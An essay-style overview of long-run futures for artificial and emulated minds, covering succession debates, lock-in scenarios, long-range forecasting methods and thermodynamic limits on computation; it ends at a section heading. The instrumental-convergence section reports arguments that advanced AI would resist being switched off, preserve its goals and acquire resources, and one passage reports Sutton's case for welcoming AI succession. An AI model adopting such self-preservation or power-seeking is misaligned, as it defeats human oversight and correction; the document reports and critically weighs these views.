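# Post-biological intelligence over very long spans of time: possible futures of artificial minds and how they are forecast

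## What is post-biological intelligence, and why expect it to have a long future?

Post-biological intelligence is intelligence that runs on something other than evolved living tissue, such as a digital computer. People who study its long-run future ask what artificial minds could become over millions to trillions of years, and whether anyone today can say anything useful about it. The work draws on astronomy, computer science and philosophy, and much of it began as fiction.

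Engineers could create such a mind either by designing one or by copying one that already exists. AI companies are trying to design one. Their usual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Copying a mind would mean whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain that is detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. In outline, a scan would record the brain's cells and connections, and a program would then compute how that network responds to incoming signals.

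In his book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a more hands-on version. *No Loyalty to DNA* (Leithauser, 1989), a New Yorker review of the book, quotes it at length. A robot surgeon works through a conscious patient's brain layer by layer, modeling each layer in software and giving the patient a button to switch between the tissue and the simulation. Once the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue. At the end, the skull is empty and the mind runs on a machine.

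An emulation begins with a human being's memories and attachments. Making one requires extremely fine scanning but might not require any theory of intelligence. A designed mind needs no scan and begins with whatever its makers managed to put there. In *AGI and Lock-in*, a paper on whether AGI could fix features of society in place, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) guess that emulation would plausibly arrive soon after AGI. Both definitions concern what the resulting mind can do, so they leave open whether it would be conscious.

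### What changes when a mind is software

Much of the case for a long future rests on the fact that software is a string of digits, which a computer can copy exactly. Human knowledge cannot be preserved this way, and Moravec complained that too much of a person's mental life is lost when they die.

A copy of a digital mind would start out with everything the original knew. It would need no childhood, so the population could grow about as fast as factories could make chips. *AGI and Lock-in* gives a rough price for running one. In 2022, eight Nvidia A100 processors rented for about ten dollars an hour. Together they perform 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations a second, probably at least as many as a human brain, though the comparison is loose because nobody knows how many operations it takes to do what a brain does. At the time, the world had enough of these chips for at most a few million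 minds of that size.

Copies also serve as backups. When a digital mind's hardware wears out, the program can move to a new machine, so in that sense the mind need not age. If copies are kept in many places, no single accident or assassination can destroy it. A stored copy would also let the mind pause for any length of time and resume mid-thought, and it lets whoever runs the system restore the mind to an earlier state if they think it has gone wrong.

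Artificial minds may also think faster than biological ones, because transistors send signals orders of magnitude faster than neurons do. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human one would live through a thousand years of subjective time, measured by how much thinking it does, in one calendar year. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that if wars and changes of power sped up in proportion, biological humans would see a great deal of turmoil in a single year.

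Finally, the owner of a program can inspect and edit it. Developers could run the same mind through thousands of simulated situations to see how it behaves, and perhaps learn to read its thoughts directly. But editing a mind could also corrupt it. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (AI that learns from trial and reward), worried that a mind could lose itself by merging in what a copy of it had learned. If a mind sent a copy to study Indonesia, for example, the data the copy brought back might contain viruses or hidden goals.

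A perfect backup preserves one state of a mind, and a mind that keeps learning moves away from that state. Moravec thought this was unavoidable because a mind that hopes to be immortal must keep adapting from the inside. A lineage of changing minds may therefore be what lasts for a million years, while the original stays unused in storage.

### The spans of time involved

The table gives round figures. The figure for complex life on Earth comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, and those for mammal species and star formation are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

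| Span | Approximate length | Multiple of recorded history |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded history | 5,000 years | 1 |
| Typical life of a mammal species | 1 million years | 200 |
| Time left for complex life on Earth | 1–2 billion years | 200,000–400,000 |
| Whole life of the Sun | 10 billion years | 2 million |
| Time until ordinary star formation ends | up to 100 trillion years | up to 20 billion |

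The second and third rows are real limits for biological humans, unless they change themselves or carry a habitable environment with them. They are not obviously limits for software that can run anywhere with energy and working hardware. This is why discussions of artificial minds so often extend to the last row, and why their claims are so hard to check.

### How the idea developed

The idea that machines could succeed humans is older than the computer. In 1863 Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, sent a newspaper the letter *Darwin Among the Machines*. He claimed that humans were creating their own successors, and that machines would one day hold the real supremacy over the world. He argued by analogy with Darwin's theory, then four years old. Machines descend from earlier machines, as the watch did from the clumsy clocks of the thirteenth century, and usefulness to people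 plays the role that natural selection plays among animals. He added that machines were changing far faster than animals do. Butler admitted that machines could not yet reproduce without human help, but he expected people to give them that ability because they would profit at each step. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of the idea of self-reproducing machines, credits the botanist Asa Gray with perhaps the first published analogy between biological and technological evolution, in 1860.

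The physicist J. D. Bernal reached a similar conclusion by starting from the human body. *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929) argues that the body is an inefficient support for thought. Bernal reckoned that a civilised worker's limbs use nine-tenths of the energy in the worker's food. He proposed keeping the brain alive in a rigid cylinder, wired to artificial senses and limbs, where it might last three hundred to a thousand years. Electrical links between brains would then produce compound minds that outlive their members, since each new member would take up the memories of the old. Synthetic parts would gradually replace the remaining brain cells. The resulting mind would contain no living tissue, even though nobody had built an AI or scanned a brain. Bernal argued that living in space would also favour this change, because a mind with no organic material needs neither air nor warmth.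 He gave the whole scheme, or something like it, about an even chance. He didn't base that estimate on a calculation, and his physiology was guesswork, but later writers have often repeated the argument from efficiency.

The British philosopher and novelist Olaf Stapledon supplied the timescale for later writing on the subject. *Last and First Men* (1930) follows eighteen human species over some two billion years, and *Star Maker* (1937) covers the whole cosmos. These novels offer no evidence about the future, but later writers took from them the habit of imagining that biology and culture keep changing for as long as the stars do.

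Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) added an engineering argument. His central claim was that human culture is carried by both genes and stored information, and that the stored information is outgrowing the genes. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, he argued, culture can continue without human biology. He called that moment a genetic takeover and extrapolated the growth of computing power to estimate when it would come. Leithauser reports Moravec's estimates that the amount of computation a dollar buys had risen a trillionfold since the start of the century, and that the largest supercomputers of the day matched the one-gram brain of a mouse.

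The historian of astronomy Steven Dick extended this idea to the whole universe. *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (Dick, 2003) defines a "postbiological universe" as one in which most intelligent life has evolved beyond flesh and blood. Dick reasoned that culture changes much faster than bodies do, and he proposed an Intelligence Principle, which holds that societies will improve intelligence as far as they can because any society that doesn't puts itself at risk. On this view, a civilisation that lasts more than about a thousand years after inventing computers will almost certainly have become post-biological, and only about one civilisation in a million would still be biological. Dick used this conclusion to argue about what searches for alien life should expect.

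The argument's weak point is the Intelligence Principle itself. Dick concedes that there is no accepted theory of cultural evolution and that he is extrapolating current trends. He also considers the objection, associated with the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, that societies might regulate such technology to preserve human nature. He answers that this resistance will fade as the principle takes effect, which assumes the point in dispute.

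The astronomer Martin Rees has since presented a similar view to general readers, notably in *On the Future* (2018). His reasons are partly physical. Chemistry and metabolism limit the size and speed of organic brains, electronic brains face much looser limits, and the Sun has more time left than evolution has had so far. Organic intelligence could therefore be a short stage between simple life and machines.

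In late 2026, AI systems match or beat skilled people at many intellectual tasks, but there is no agreement that any of them is an AGI. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive range from the next few years to the middle of the century or later. Earlier forecasts also varied. In 1988, Moravec expected humanlike performance from a ten-thousand-dollar personal computer in forty years. In the preface to his next book, Moravec (1998) again gave a figure of forty years, this time for humanlike competence from a thousand-dollar machine. The spread matters little for arguments on the timescales in the table, since a fifty-year delay is short even compared with Dick's threshold of a thousand years.

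### Successors: pride or loss?

Writers who agree that machines will take over disagree sharply about how to feel about it. Moravec expected robots to displace humans as the dominant form of life, but when Platt profiled him, he was not worried. He regarded the machines as descendants, so he called them "mind children".

Sutton is the best-known current defender of this attitude. His talk abstract, *The future of AI*, describes AI as the next big step in the development of the universe, something to embrace with pride. He argued to Patel that succession is inevitable for four reasons: no government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant view of how to run the world; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they will not stop at the human level; and over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power. The successors might be AI systems or humans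 augmented by AI, and he allows that the result could be good or bad. He adds that people can choose whether to treat them as offspring or as strangers. The Schwartz Reisman Institute reports that he also thinks keeping powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical.

Patel accepted all four steps but still objected. He argued that kinship with our successors guarantees nothing, since the Nazis were human and nobody would calmly hand the future to a generation of them. He compared shaping our successors to raising children, where parents don't dictate a career but do try to pass on honesty and a refusal to do harm. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to pass on and thought it better to work towards local goals than to try to steer the universe, though he agreed that change should be voluntary. This doesn't seem to answer Patel's objection. Even if succession is certain,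 some successors would be much worse than others, and people now may have some influence over which ones they get. The first step is also less secure than the rest, because it describes the present state of world politics, which could change.

Leithauser instead attributed the loss to the end of mortality. People appreciate *Hamlet* or *Gilgamesh* across centuries because they share their writers' helplessness before death. An immortal being might not share it. On this view, humans would in effect make themselves extinct on the day they made themselves immortal. The objection is strongest against emulation, which is meant to let a person survive. A designed AI is not meant to preserve anyone, so the worry about it is closer to Patel's.

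The older writers were more ambivalent. Butler thought humans might live rather well as the machines' domestic animals, but he ended his letter by calling for the destruction of every machine. Bernal imagined humanity splitting in two. A transformed minority would live in space, and the rest would stay on an Earth run as a "human zoo", managed so well that its inhabitants would never notice they were in one.

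### Five rival claims about the long run

Views about succession usually carry a forecast of what happens next. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman sort the possibilities into five claims:

- Early extinction: humanity will almost certainly die out within the next million years.
- Darwinian spread: competition drives intelligent life out among the stars and quickly shapes it towards maximal reproductive fitness.
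- Moral convergence: reflection reliably leads intelligent life to some particular higher goal, such as the happiness of all creatures.
- Permanent unpredictability: there will never be a time when anyone could predict what intelligent beings will choose over the following thousand years.
- Early stabilisation: it is possible to hold many features of society steady for millions or trillions of years, but in many different forms, so the long run depends on what happens early.

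On the first three views, the outcome is more or less fixed already. On the fourth, it never becomes fixed. On the fifth, it is open now but could become fixed fairly soon.

Early extinction is the easiest to quantify. If "almost certainly" means a 99% chance within a million years, and the risk is the same every year, the yearly risk has to be about 1 in 220,000. Treating humans as an average mammal species gives only about a 63% chance over the same period. By the figures Dick cites, catastrophes as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs happen once in tens of millions of years, which is a chance of less than 10% per million years. So the claim depends on dangers that humans create. If one of those dangers is AI that outlives its makers, human extinction would not be the end of intelligence.

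The earlier writers don't fit the list neatly. Dick's picture resembles Darwinian spread, except that success depends on intelligence rather than the number of offspring. Butler's machines, free of jealousy and greed, suggest something like moral convergence. Bernal's view is closest to permanent unpredictability. He wrote that beings who get what they want become different and then want something new, and that greater wisdom will not make them safer, because they will take greater risks.

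*AGI and Lock-in* argues for early stabilisation, mainly as a claim about what is feasible. It concludes that, barring contact with aliens, a society could more likely than not stay stable for a trillion years, and it puts the probability at 20% or more even on a cautious reading. The paper considers permanent unpredictability unlikely, but grants that someone could reasonably expect any of the first three outcomes. The claims can also overlap, since stability might be possible but never chosen, or most people might reach similar values through reflection before anything became fixed.

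Part of their case depends on technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which all major technologies have been invented. New technologies have often unsettled old values. Farming brought people together in large groups and favoured hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism to spread. After maturity, that source of upheaval would be gone. They think a sufficiently dominant institution could remain stable even before then, so their argument does not depend entirely on reaching maturity. But nobody has shown that important inventions will ever run out, and if they don't, permanent unpredictability seems much more plausible than the argument suggests.

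## How are forecasts over millions or trillions of years made?

Nobody has a tested way to predict what intelligent beings will choose a million years from now. Most forecasts over very long spans therefore cover what such beings could do, whatever they chose, or what would follow if certain conditions held. Such claims are possible even if the beings' choices are permanently unpredictable. The six main methods are arguments from physical limits, exploratory engineering, arguments from selection, reasoning about what almost any goal requires, scenario building, and a statistical rule that uses only a thing's age.

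### Feasible, likely and conditional claims

These methods produce three kinds of statement that people often confuse. The first is about what is feasible. "An artificial civilisation could cross the galaxy" is true if physics allows the journey and some workable design exists, even if nobody ever goes. The second is about what is likely, such as "An artificial civilisation will probably cross the galaxy." The third is conditional, such as "If colonists compete and nobody restrains them, the fastest will reach each star first." Someone can accept this statement while thinking the condition will never hold.

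To argue that something feasible is also likely, a forecaster has to add that somebody will want to do it and that nothing will stop them. If the forecast is conditional, she needs a probability for the condition. Even then, a very confident conditional forecast can leave the outcome's overall probability almost entirely open. Suppose she is 90% sure that B will happen if A does, but gives A only a 10% chance. The probability of B could then be anywhere from 9% (0.9 × 0.1) to 99%, because she has not yet estimated how likely B is if A is false.

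### Upper bounds from physical limits

In an argument from physical limits, forecasters start with a law that no technology can get around and work out the most that any civilisation could achieve. They don't need to make assumptions about motives.

A 1964 forecast by the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev shows how such a limit can stop a trend. According to *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024), Kardashev assumed that human energy use would keep growing by 1% a year and saw no reason to expect much slower growth. At that rate, it would match the output of the Sun in 3,200 years and of a hundred billion Suns in 5,800 years. The speed of light rules out the second figure. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, and nothing launched from Earth can travel more than 5,800 light-years in 5,800 years, so nobody could be collecting the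 output of a whole galaxy by then.

Some limits are deadlines for using a resource before it is gone. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the futures researcher Anders Sandberg gave the example of deuterium, a form of hydrogen that can serve as fusion fuel. The Big Bang made most of it, and the supply is gradually shrinking. Sandberg said he can't predict what will happen from limits alone, because he doesn't know what goals future people will have. He wants to know how close a civilisation would be to the limits of what is possible, and where it would have room to do much more.

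Upper bounds are fairly robust because an unforeseen engineering problem can only lower the true maximum, which leaves the bound correct. A bound fails only if the physics behind it is wrong or if someone has applied it to the wrong thing.

### Lower bounds from exploratory engineering

Exploratory engineering addresses the same question by finding a lower bound on what is possible. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Anders Sandberg on Exploratory Engineering, Value Diversity, and Grand Futures* (2023), Sandberg describes it as designing things that nobody can build yet. The designer uses only well-understood physics and engineering principles, adds a safety factor wherever there is doubt, and ignores the budget. Future engineers might laugh at the result, but if the design is sound, at least that much is possible.

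His historical example is a study from the late 1930s in which the British Interplanetary Society worked out how a solid-fuel rocket could take a person to the Moon and back. After the war, the society revised the plan using what people had learned from Germany's liquid-fuelled V-2. The society had claimed only that the trip was possible, which Apollo confirmed with a quite different spacecraft. Nobody built either of the society's designs, so they remain untested.

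The best-known work of this kind is *Nanosystems* (1992), in which the engineer Eric Drexler analysed machine parts made with atomic precision. Sandberg explains that Drexler chose diamond-like materials because he could calculate how they would behave. Proteins might have been a more practical starting point, but they were much harder to simulate in the early 1990s. Designers using this method typically choose whatever is easiest to prove things about, so their designs are a poor guide to what anyone will actually build. A proof that a part would work also doesn't show how to make it. Sandberg simply assumes the parts can be made when he begins his summary with "If we could somehow make these gears out of diamond".

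A lower bound is easier to overturn than an upper bound, because one overlooked obstacle can invalidate it. Whole-brain emulation is an example. At a workshop Sandberg organised in Oxford, neuroscientists calculated how much data a full brain scan would produce and said nobody could store it. Computer scientists there replied that the data could be compressed. The storage problem seems to have been solvable, but researchers still don't know how to get from images of a sliced brain to the settings of each neuron that a simulation needs. Exploratory engineering has therefore shown that some steps of emulation are possible and which problem to work on next, but Sandberg doesn't claim it has shown that emulation itself is possible.

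Even if a design is sound, it is uncertain whether anyone would use it. Sandberg once calculated that solar panels over part of the Sahara could supply enough power to run all of humanity as software indefinitely, with little effect on the biosphere. He told 80,000 Hours that he thought this future was slightly unlikely, because someone would eventually want to go and see the rest of the universe.

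### What selection would favour

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, wanted to predict behaviour without guessing at motives. He thought astronomers had been relying on intuition. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that aggressive societies destroy themselves, and so expected the survivors to spread very slowly. Michael Papagiannis expected a galaxy full of "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations". Other writers thought that life fills every available niche, and predicted rapid expansion. These conclusions all depended heavily on the motives each writer assumed.

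Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, concedes that forecasting how advanced civilisations will behave can look hopeless because their technology and preferences are so uncertain. But he argues that if nothing can travel faster than light, selection may eventually determine how colonists at the frontier behave. Colonists may have different goals, but those who move slowly will fall behind the frontier. An observer could therefore predict frontier behaviour without knowing what most colonists prefer.

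Unusually, this method gets stronger as the time span gets longer. If two lineages started at equal size and one multiplied by an extra 1% per century, nobody would notice the difference over a human lifetime. After 100,000 years, the faster lineage would outnumber the other by about 21,000 to one, provided its advantage passed reliably from each generation to the next.

In his model of interstellar colonisation, Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies are free to act on those values, and that waves of colonisation begin far enough apart for selection to take hold. He also assumes that nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed stars, so whoever arrives first gets them. He calls these assumptions reasonable, but not the only reasonable ones. His predictions depend on them, and would not apply if a powerful government controlled expansion from the start.

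He also holds technology fixed, because he thinks engineers will eventually have explored most useful designs. This again assumes technological maturity, which is just as uncertain here. Sandberg told Hear This Idea that the philosopher Toby Ord and the computer scientist Peter Eckersley had disagreed about it. Ord thought humanity would probably have run out of fundamentally new technologies by the time it met aliens, while Eckersley thought people could go on combining inventions more or less endlessly. Sandberg didn't know whether we were near the end of technological development or just at the start.

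### What almost any goal requires

Unlike selection, which needs a population of competitors, instrumental convergence could apply to a single mind. This is the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to want the same means. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design would try to protect themselves, preserve their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources, unless their makers took care to prevent it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). For example, an AI that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to build cathedrals can both do more with extra energy, and neither can work towards its goal if it is switched off.

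The core of the argument about resources is almost mathematical. If an agent can leave spare resources unused, it can do everything with more resources that it could do with fewer. The best result it can achieve therefore never gets worse as its resources grow. This holds for every goal that concerns only results.

But V may also stop rising. An agent that wants to solve one equation has no use for another galaxy's resources once it has the answer, unless it wants to keep checking its work forever. The formula also leaves out that acquiring resources takes time and may provoke rivals. Some goals restrict conduct, so an agent that cares about never taking what belongs to others will turn down resources that would help with its other projects.

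The method therefore implies that an agent will probably expand if it plans well, has lasting goals that it can always advance further, and can expand using few resources. This makes expansion a serious possibility even without the assumption that machines would be greedy. The method doesn't give the probability that artificial minds will have lasting goals of this kind, which depends on how people build them and what happens to them afterwards.

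Convergence and selection can support the same forecast, such as expansion, for different reasons. Selection could favour expansion even if most minds had no interest in it, as long as a few wanted to expand and passed that desire on. Convergence could lead a mind to expand even if it had no rivals.

### Building scenarios

Scenario builders describe several internally consistent futures instead of making a single forecast. Shell pioneered the technique in corporate planning, and climate scientists use emissions scenarios that run to 2100. A few researchers have tried it over much longer spans.

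Baum and colleagues, in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (2019), consider the whole period over which civilisation could continue to exist. They discuss four types of path:

- Status quo: civilisation stays broadly as it is now.
- Catastrophe: one or more events do it serious harm.
- Technological transformation: radical technology puts it on a fundamentally different course.
- Astronomical: it expands beyond Earth into the parts of the universe it can reach.

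They conclude that the status quo is unlikely to last into the distant future, partly because of slow astronomical changes. They also conclude that several paths of the other types appear possible, which is a claim about feasibility, not likelihood. The types can overlap. If an AI civilisation wiped out humanity and then settled the galaxy, it would fit the last three at once. The list therefore helps forecasters check that they haven't missed a broad possibility, but they can't simply divide 100% probability between the four types.

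Haqq-Misra and colleagues used a more mechanical procedure. They wanted to know what kinds of technology astronomers might detect on other planets, so they worked out scenarios for Earth's own technology a thousand years from now. They built the set in five steps:

1. They described society by its economy (scarcity or plenty), its politics (rule by one, few, all or none) and its structure (hierarchical or distributed). That gives 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 combinations.
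2. They described technology by its overlap with the biosphere, its distribution in space, whether anyone plans it, how far machines act without people, and the size of its smallest connected parts. That gives 5 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 360 combinations, and 5,760 when paired with the 16 societies.
3. They scored every pair of values within each group for consistency, from 0 to 3, and threw out combinations containing a poorly matched pair. Rule by one person didn't fit with a distributed society, for instance. Three societies and eleven technologies survived, making 33 combinations.
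4. They gave each society and each technology a guiding myth, such as "survival of the fittest", and kept the 16 combinations whose myths seemed compatible.
5. They merged technologies that were much alike, which left ten scenarios.

The researchers used Anthropic's language model Claude to draft arguments for and against the pairings and to write first descriptions of the worlds. They found some errors in its assessments and made the decisions themselves. They then filled in each world by asking how its people would meet needs such as food and safety, and what they would have to build to do so.

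Growth has stopped at a stable level in three of the ten scenarios and continues in four. Civilisation has collapsed into a stable state in two, and swings between growth and collapse in one. Only one scenario has growth rapid enough to lead to interstellar expansion. In "Deus Ex Machina", the scenario most relevant to post-biological intelligence, sentient AI leaves Earth, builds huge structures across the solar system and explores beyond it. It also leaves the remaining humans a few technologies that free them from scarcity.

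Haqq-Misra and colleagues decline to give any of the ten scenarios a probability. Nor should each be read as having a 10% chance, because the number of scenarios depends on how technologies were merged in the last step, where one scenario absorbed four technologies and others only one. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2025), a follow-up that reuses the ten scenarios, likewise treats them as projections of what might happen, not predictions.

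The starting assumptions also shape the results. Every scenario assumes that humans survive and remain one species, which rules out any future containing only machines. The only scenario with a single ruler gives that ruler technology broadly similar to today's, so no scenario has one authority commanding highly autonomous machines. That possibility matters a great deal for the claim of early stabilisation. The researchers suggest that up to nine of the scenarios could last much longer than a thousand years, but they didn't design the selection procedure to test that.

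### Gott's rule: predicting the future from age alone

In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, published in *Nature*, the astrophysicist Gott (1993) tried to make a forecast from almost no information. He applied to time the idea that observers shouldn't assume they occupy a special place. Under this principle, someone who comes across a thing partway through its existence should treat that moment as a random point in its life.

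Let T be the thing's total lifetime and x the fraction that has already passed. Its past is then xT and its future is (1 − x)T, so:

future / past = (1 − x) / x

If the moment is random, x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it has a 95% chance of lying between 1/40 and 39/40. The ratio of future to past is 39 when x is 1/40 and 1/39 when x is 39/40. So, with 95% confidence, the thing will last for another 1/39 to 39 times its current age. More generally, the chance that its future is at least Y times as long as its past is 1/(1 + Y).

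*Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so under the rule the species should last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Its chance of surviving another million years, five times its past, is one in six. Extinction within that time is therefore about 83% likely, below the 99% used earlier for the early-extinction claim. The chance of lasting another trillion years is about one in five million. In *New Scientist*, Gott defended the estimate as possibly the best available, since nobody has data on how long other intelligent species last.

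The main objection is that the answer depends on the reference class, the set from which the observer is assumed to be a random draw. In *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias* (2002), Bostrom points out that the human population has grown so much that a random human is more likely to live late than early. He therefore measures the age of the species in births, about 60 billion so far. The table compares this with other choices, converting births into years by assuming a steady population of 12 billion people who each live for 80 years.

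| What the observer counts | Past so far | 95% range for the future |
|---|---|---|
| Years of *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 years | 5,100 to 7.8 million years |
| Human births | 60 billion births | 10 to 16,000 years |
| Years of recorded history | 5,000 years | 130 to 195,000 years |
| Years of electronic computing | 80 years | 2 to 3,100 years |

Changing the unit from years to births lowers the upper limit from millions of years to thousands, though nothing about the world has changed. Gott might reply that the present is a special time in the history of computing, and he did exclude cases like predicting the length of a marriage at the wedding. But Bostrom notes that Gott never explains in any detail how to tell when the rule applies.

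The philosopher Brian Weatherson showed in *Against the Copernicans* (2007) that the rule can contradict common sense. In his example, play A has been running for 100 weeks and play B for 10. By the rule, B has a 50% chance of lasting another 10 weeks. But "both plays are running" has also been true for 10 weeks, so it too has a 50% chance of staying true for another 10. Together these figures imply that if B is still running after those 10 weeks, A is certain to be running too, which is absurd. Commenters replied that the rule doesn't apply to all three descriptions at once. That may be right, but users then need some other way to choose the description.

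Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, identifies a different error. Half of a large random group of dogs will be in the first half of their lives, but that doesn't give a particular twelve-year-old dog an even chance of reaching twenty-four. Once an observer knows a thing's age, the prediction depends on what she already believed about how long such things last. Gott's formula is correct only for one set of prior beliefs, in which no timescale stands out. In 1999, Caves offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each of six dogs over ten years old, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog wouldn't live to twice its age. Gott declined, and Caves later confirmed that he would have won all six bets.

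Gott ran a larger test on the 313 world leaders in power on the day his paper appeared. He reported a success rate of 94.55%, with one case still undecided. By Caves's reasoning, a group of leaders picked without regard to how long they had been in office should give roughly this result, but that doesn't justify the forecast for any one leader whose time in office is already known.

A more modest version of the rule is still defensible. Monton and Kierland (2006), in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and finds one that has been erupting for a few minutes and another that has been erupting for years. It seems sensible to expect the second to continue for longer. Caves also accepts the rule when nobody can identify a relevant time scale. The rule is poorly suited to the human species, since biologists know roughly how long mammal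 species last. It is hardly better suited to artificial minds, because physics supplies several time scales that bear on their survival, such as the remaining life of the Sun.

A related argument by the philosopher John Leslie does take prior beliefs into account. In Bostrom's worked example, someone starts out 95% confident that 200 trillion humans will ever live and 5% confident that only 200 billion will. A randomly chosen human is a thousand times more likely to be about the 60-billionth if the total is 200 billion, so taking their own place in the birth order into account raises the 5% to about 98%. Bostrom thinks the argument ultimately fails, though he says that nobody has yet refuted it. Its implications also depend on the reference class. If artificial minds belong in the same class as humans, the argument counts against every future in which they are numerous. If they don't, humanity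 could end soon and be followed by any number of machines.

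## How much thinking do the laws of physics allow, and how fast?

A mind that runs on a machine needs energy, has to get rid of heat and must wait for signals to cross it. Physicists can quantify all three, but their figures apply to computation, and converting them into amounts of thinking requires a further guess.

### The price of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that only the steps of a computation that lose information have to give off heat (Lloyd 2000, *Ultimate physical limits to computation*). The mathematician John von Neumann had speculated that every logical operation must give off heat.

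The simplest such step is erasure, which resets a bit to 0 whether it held 0 or 1. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, derive its price from two standard laws of physics. For a single bit, the argument has four steps:

1. The entropy of a system with W equally likely states is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A bit that could equally well be 0 or 1 has two states and an entropy of k ln 2. Once erased, it has one state and no entropy.
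2. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall. The surroundings must therefore gain at least k ln 2.
3. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q. So Q must be at least kT ln 2.
4. Energy is conserved, so whoever erases the bit has to supply that much work.

The result is the Landauer limit:

E = kT ln 2

Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K, about room temperature. At 3 K, roughly the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, the limit is a hundred times smaller, so a joule could erase more bits in a colder universe.

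Erasing data usually releases heat, but it doesn't have to. Bennett and colleagues argue that the underlying resource is negentropy, meaning how far a system is from its maximum entropy. One bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit of data at any temperature. The energy requirement applies when the entropy goes into surroundings that are already at a uniform temperature T.

The philosophers John Earman and John Norton objected that Landauer's principle isn't independent of the second law. Bennett largely concedes this in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011). That dependence makes the limit about as secure as the second law itself, which should reassure forecasters. Orly Shenker argued that a computer following a known program passes through a single chain of states, so no information is lost. Bennett replies that a machine built to merge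 two paths still wastes entropy when the barrier between them drops, even if only one path was in use.

*On Landauer's principle and bound for infinite systems* (2017) reports that experiments have confirmed the principle's predictions. Ordinary hardware uses far more energy than the minimum the principle requires. *The ultimate physical limits to reversibility* (Garner and Vedral, 2016) puts the computers of the time at least five or six orders of magnitude above that minimum.

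### Computing without erasing

A reversible computation is one whose inputs can always be worked out from its outputs. NOT, which swaps 0 and 1, is reversible, but AND isn't, because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. A reversible version of AND keeps both inputs and adds a third bit, which flips only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the answer.

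Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, showed in 1973 that any computation can work this way. The computer saves its intermediate results, copies the final answer, and runs backwards to clear the intermediate results. In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999), Sandberg reports that later versions of the procedure need only modestly more time and memory than the original computation.

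In principle, then, thinking could use almost no energy. However, some of Bennett's models are machines that random thermal motion carries along, with a weak push in the right direction, and their energy loss per step approaches zero only as their speed does. Other models run at full speed without loss, but only in perfect isolation from heat and noise.

Clearing memory also takes energy. A mind that keeps learning eventually fills its memory, and erasing N bits of unwanted data to make room uses at least N times the Landauer limit. Running its computation backwards can't clear data that came from outside without this energy, because the outside world doesn't run backwards with it.

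Correcting errors creates the same problem, because it turns many faulty states into one correct state and so loses information. A machine can delay this loss by moving the faulty bit into a spare one, but it later has to erase the spare. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) conclude in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that even a civilisation at the limits of physics would have to do some of this erasing.

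A very cold computer might not have to correct many errors. The chance that heat flips a stored bit scales as e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy barrier holding the bit in place, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. For a barrier of 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about the strength of a molecular bond, this factor is roughly 3 × 10⁻¹¹ at 300 K and effectively zero at 3 K. At 3 K, cosmic rays and faulty parts would be the main sources of error.

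### How many brains could the Sun power?

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If a civilisation spent all of it on erasing bits at 300 K, it could manage:

3.8 × 10²⁶ / 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second

Turning this into a number of minds takes two more assumptions. The first is that one brain needs 10¹⁶ operations a second, the upper figure from *AGI and Lock-in*. The second is that each operation erases 1,000 bits. Adding two 32-bit numbers and keeping only the sum loses about 32 bits, and the rest allows for intermediate results that the chip overwrites. One brain's worth of computing would then take 10¹⁹ bit erasures a second and use about 0.03 watts at the Landauer limit.

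| Operations per second for one brain | Bits erased per operation | Brains the Sun could run |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1.3 × 10³² |
| 10¹⁶ | 1,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |
| 10¹⁸ | 1,000,000 | 1.3 × 10²³ |

The estimate in the middle row allows more than a billion billion brains for every person now alive. It is a rough estimate, because the reasonable-sounding changes in the other rows move it by nine orders of magnitude.

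Another approach is to compare power use instead of counting operations. A living brain runs on about 20 watts, so the Sun's output could power 2 × 10²⁵ equally efficient brains. This doesn't guarantee that anyone could run that many emulations, because simulating a physical process can take far more steps than the process itself. But even the lowest figure in the table is more than ten trillion times the present human population.

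### Lloyd's bound for a kilogram of matter

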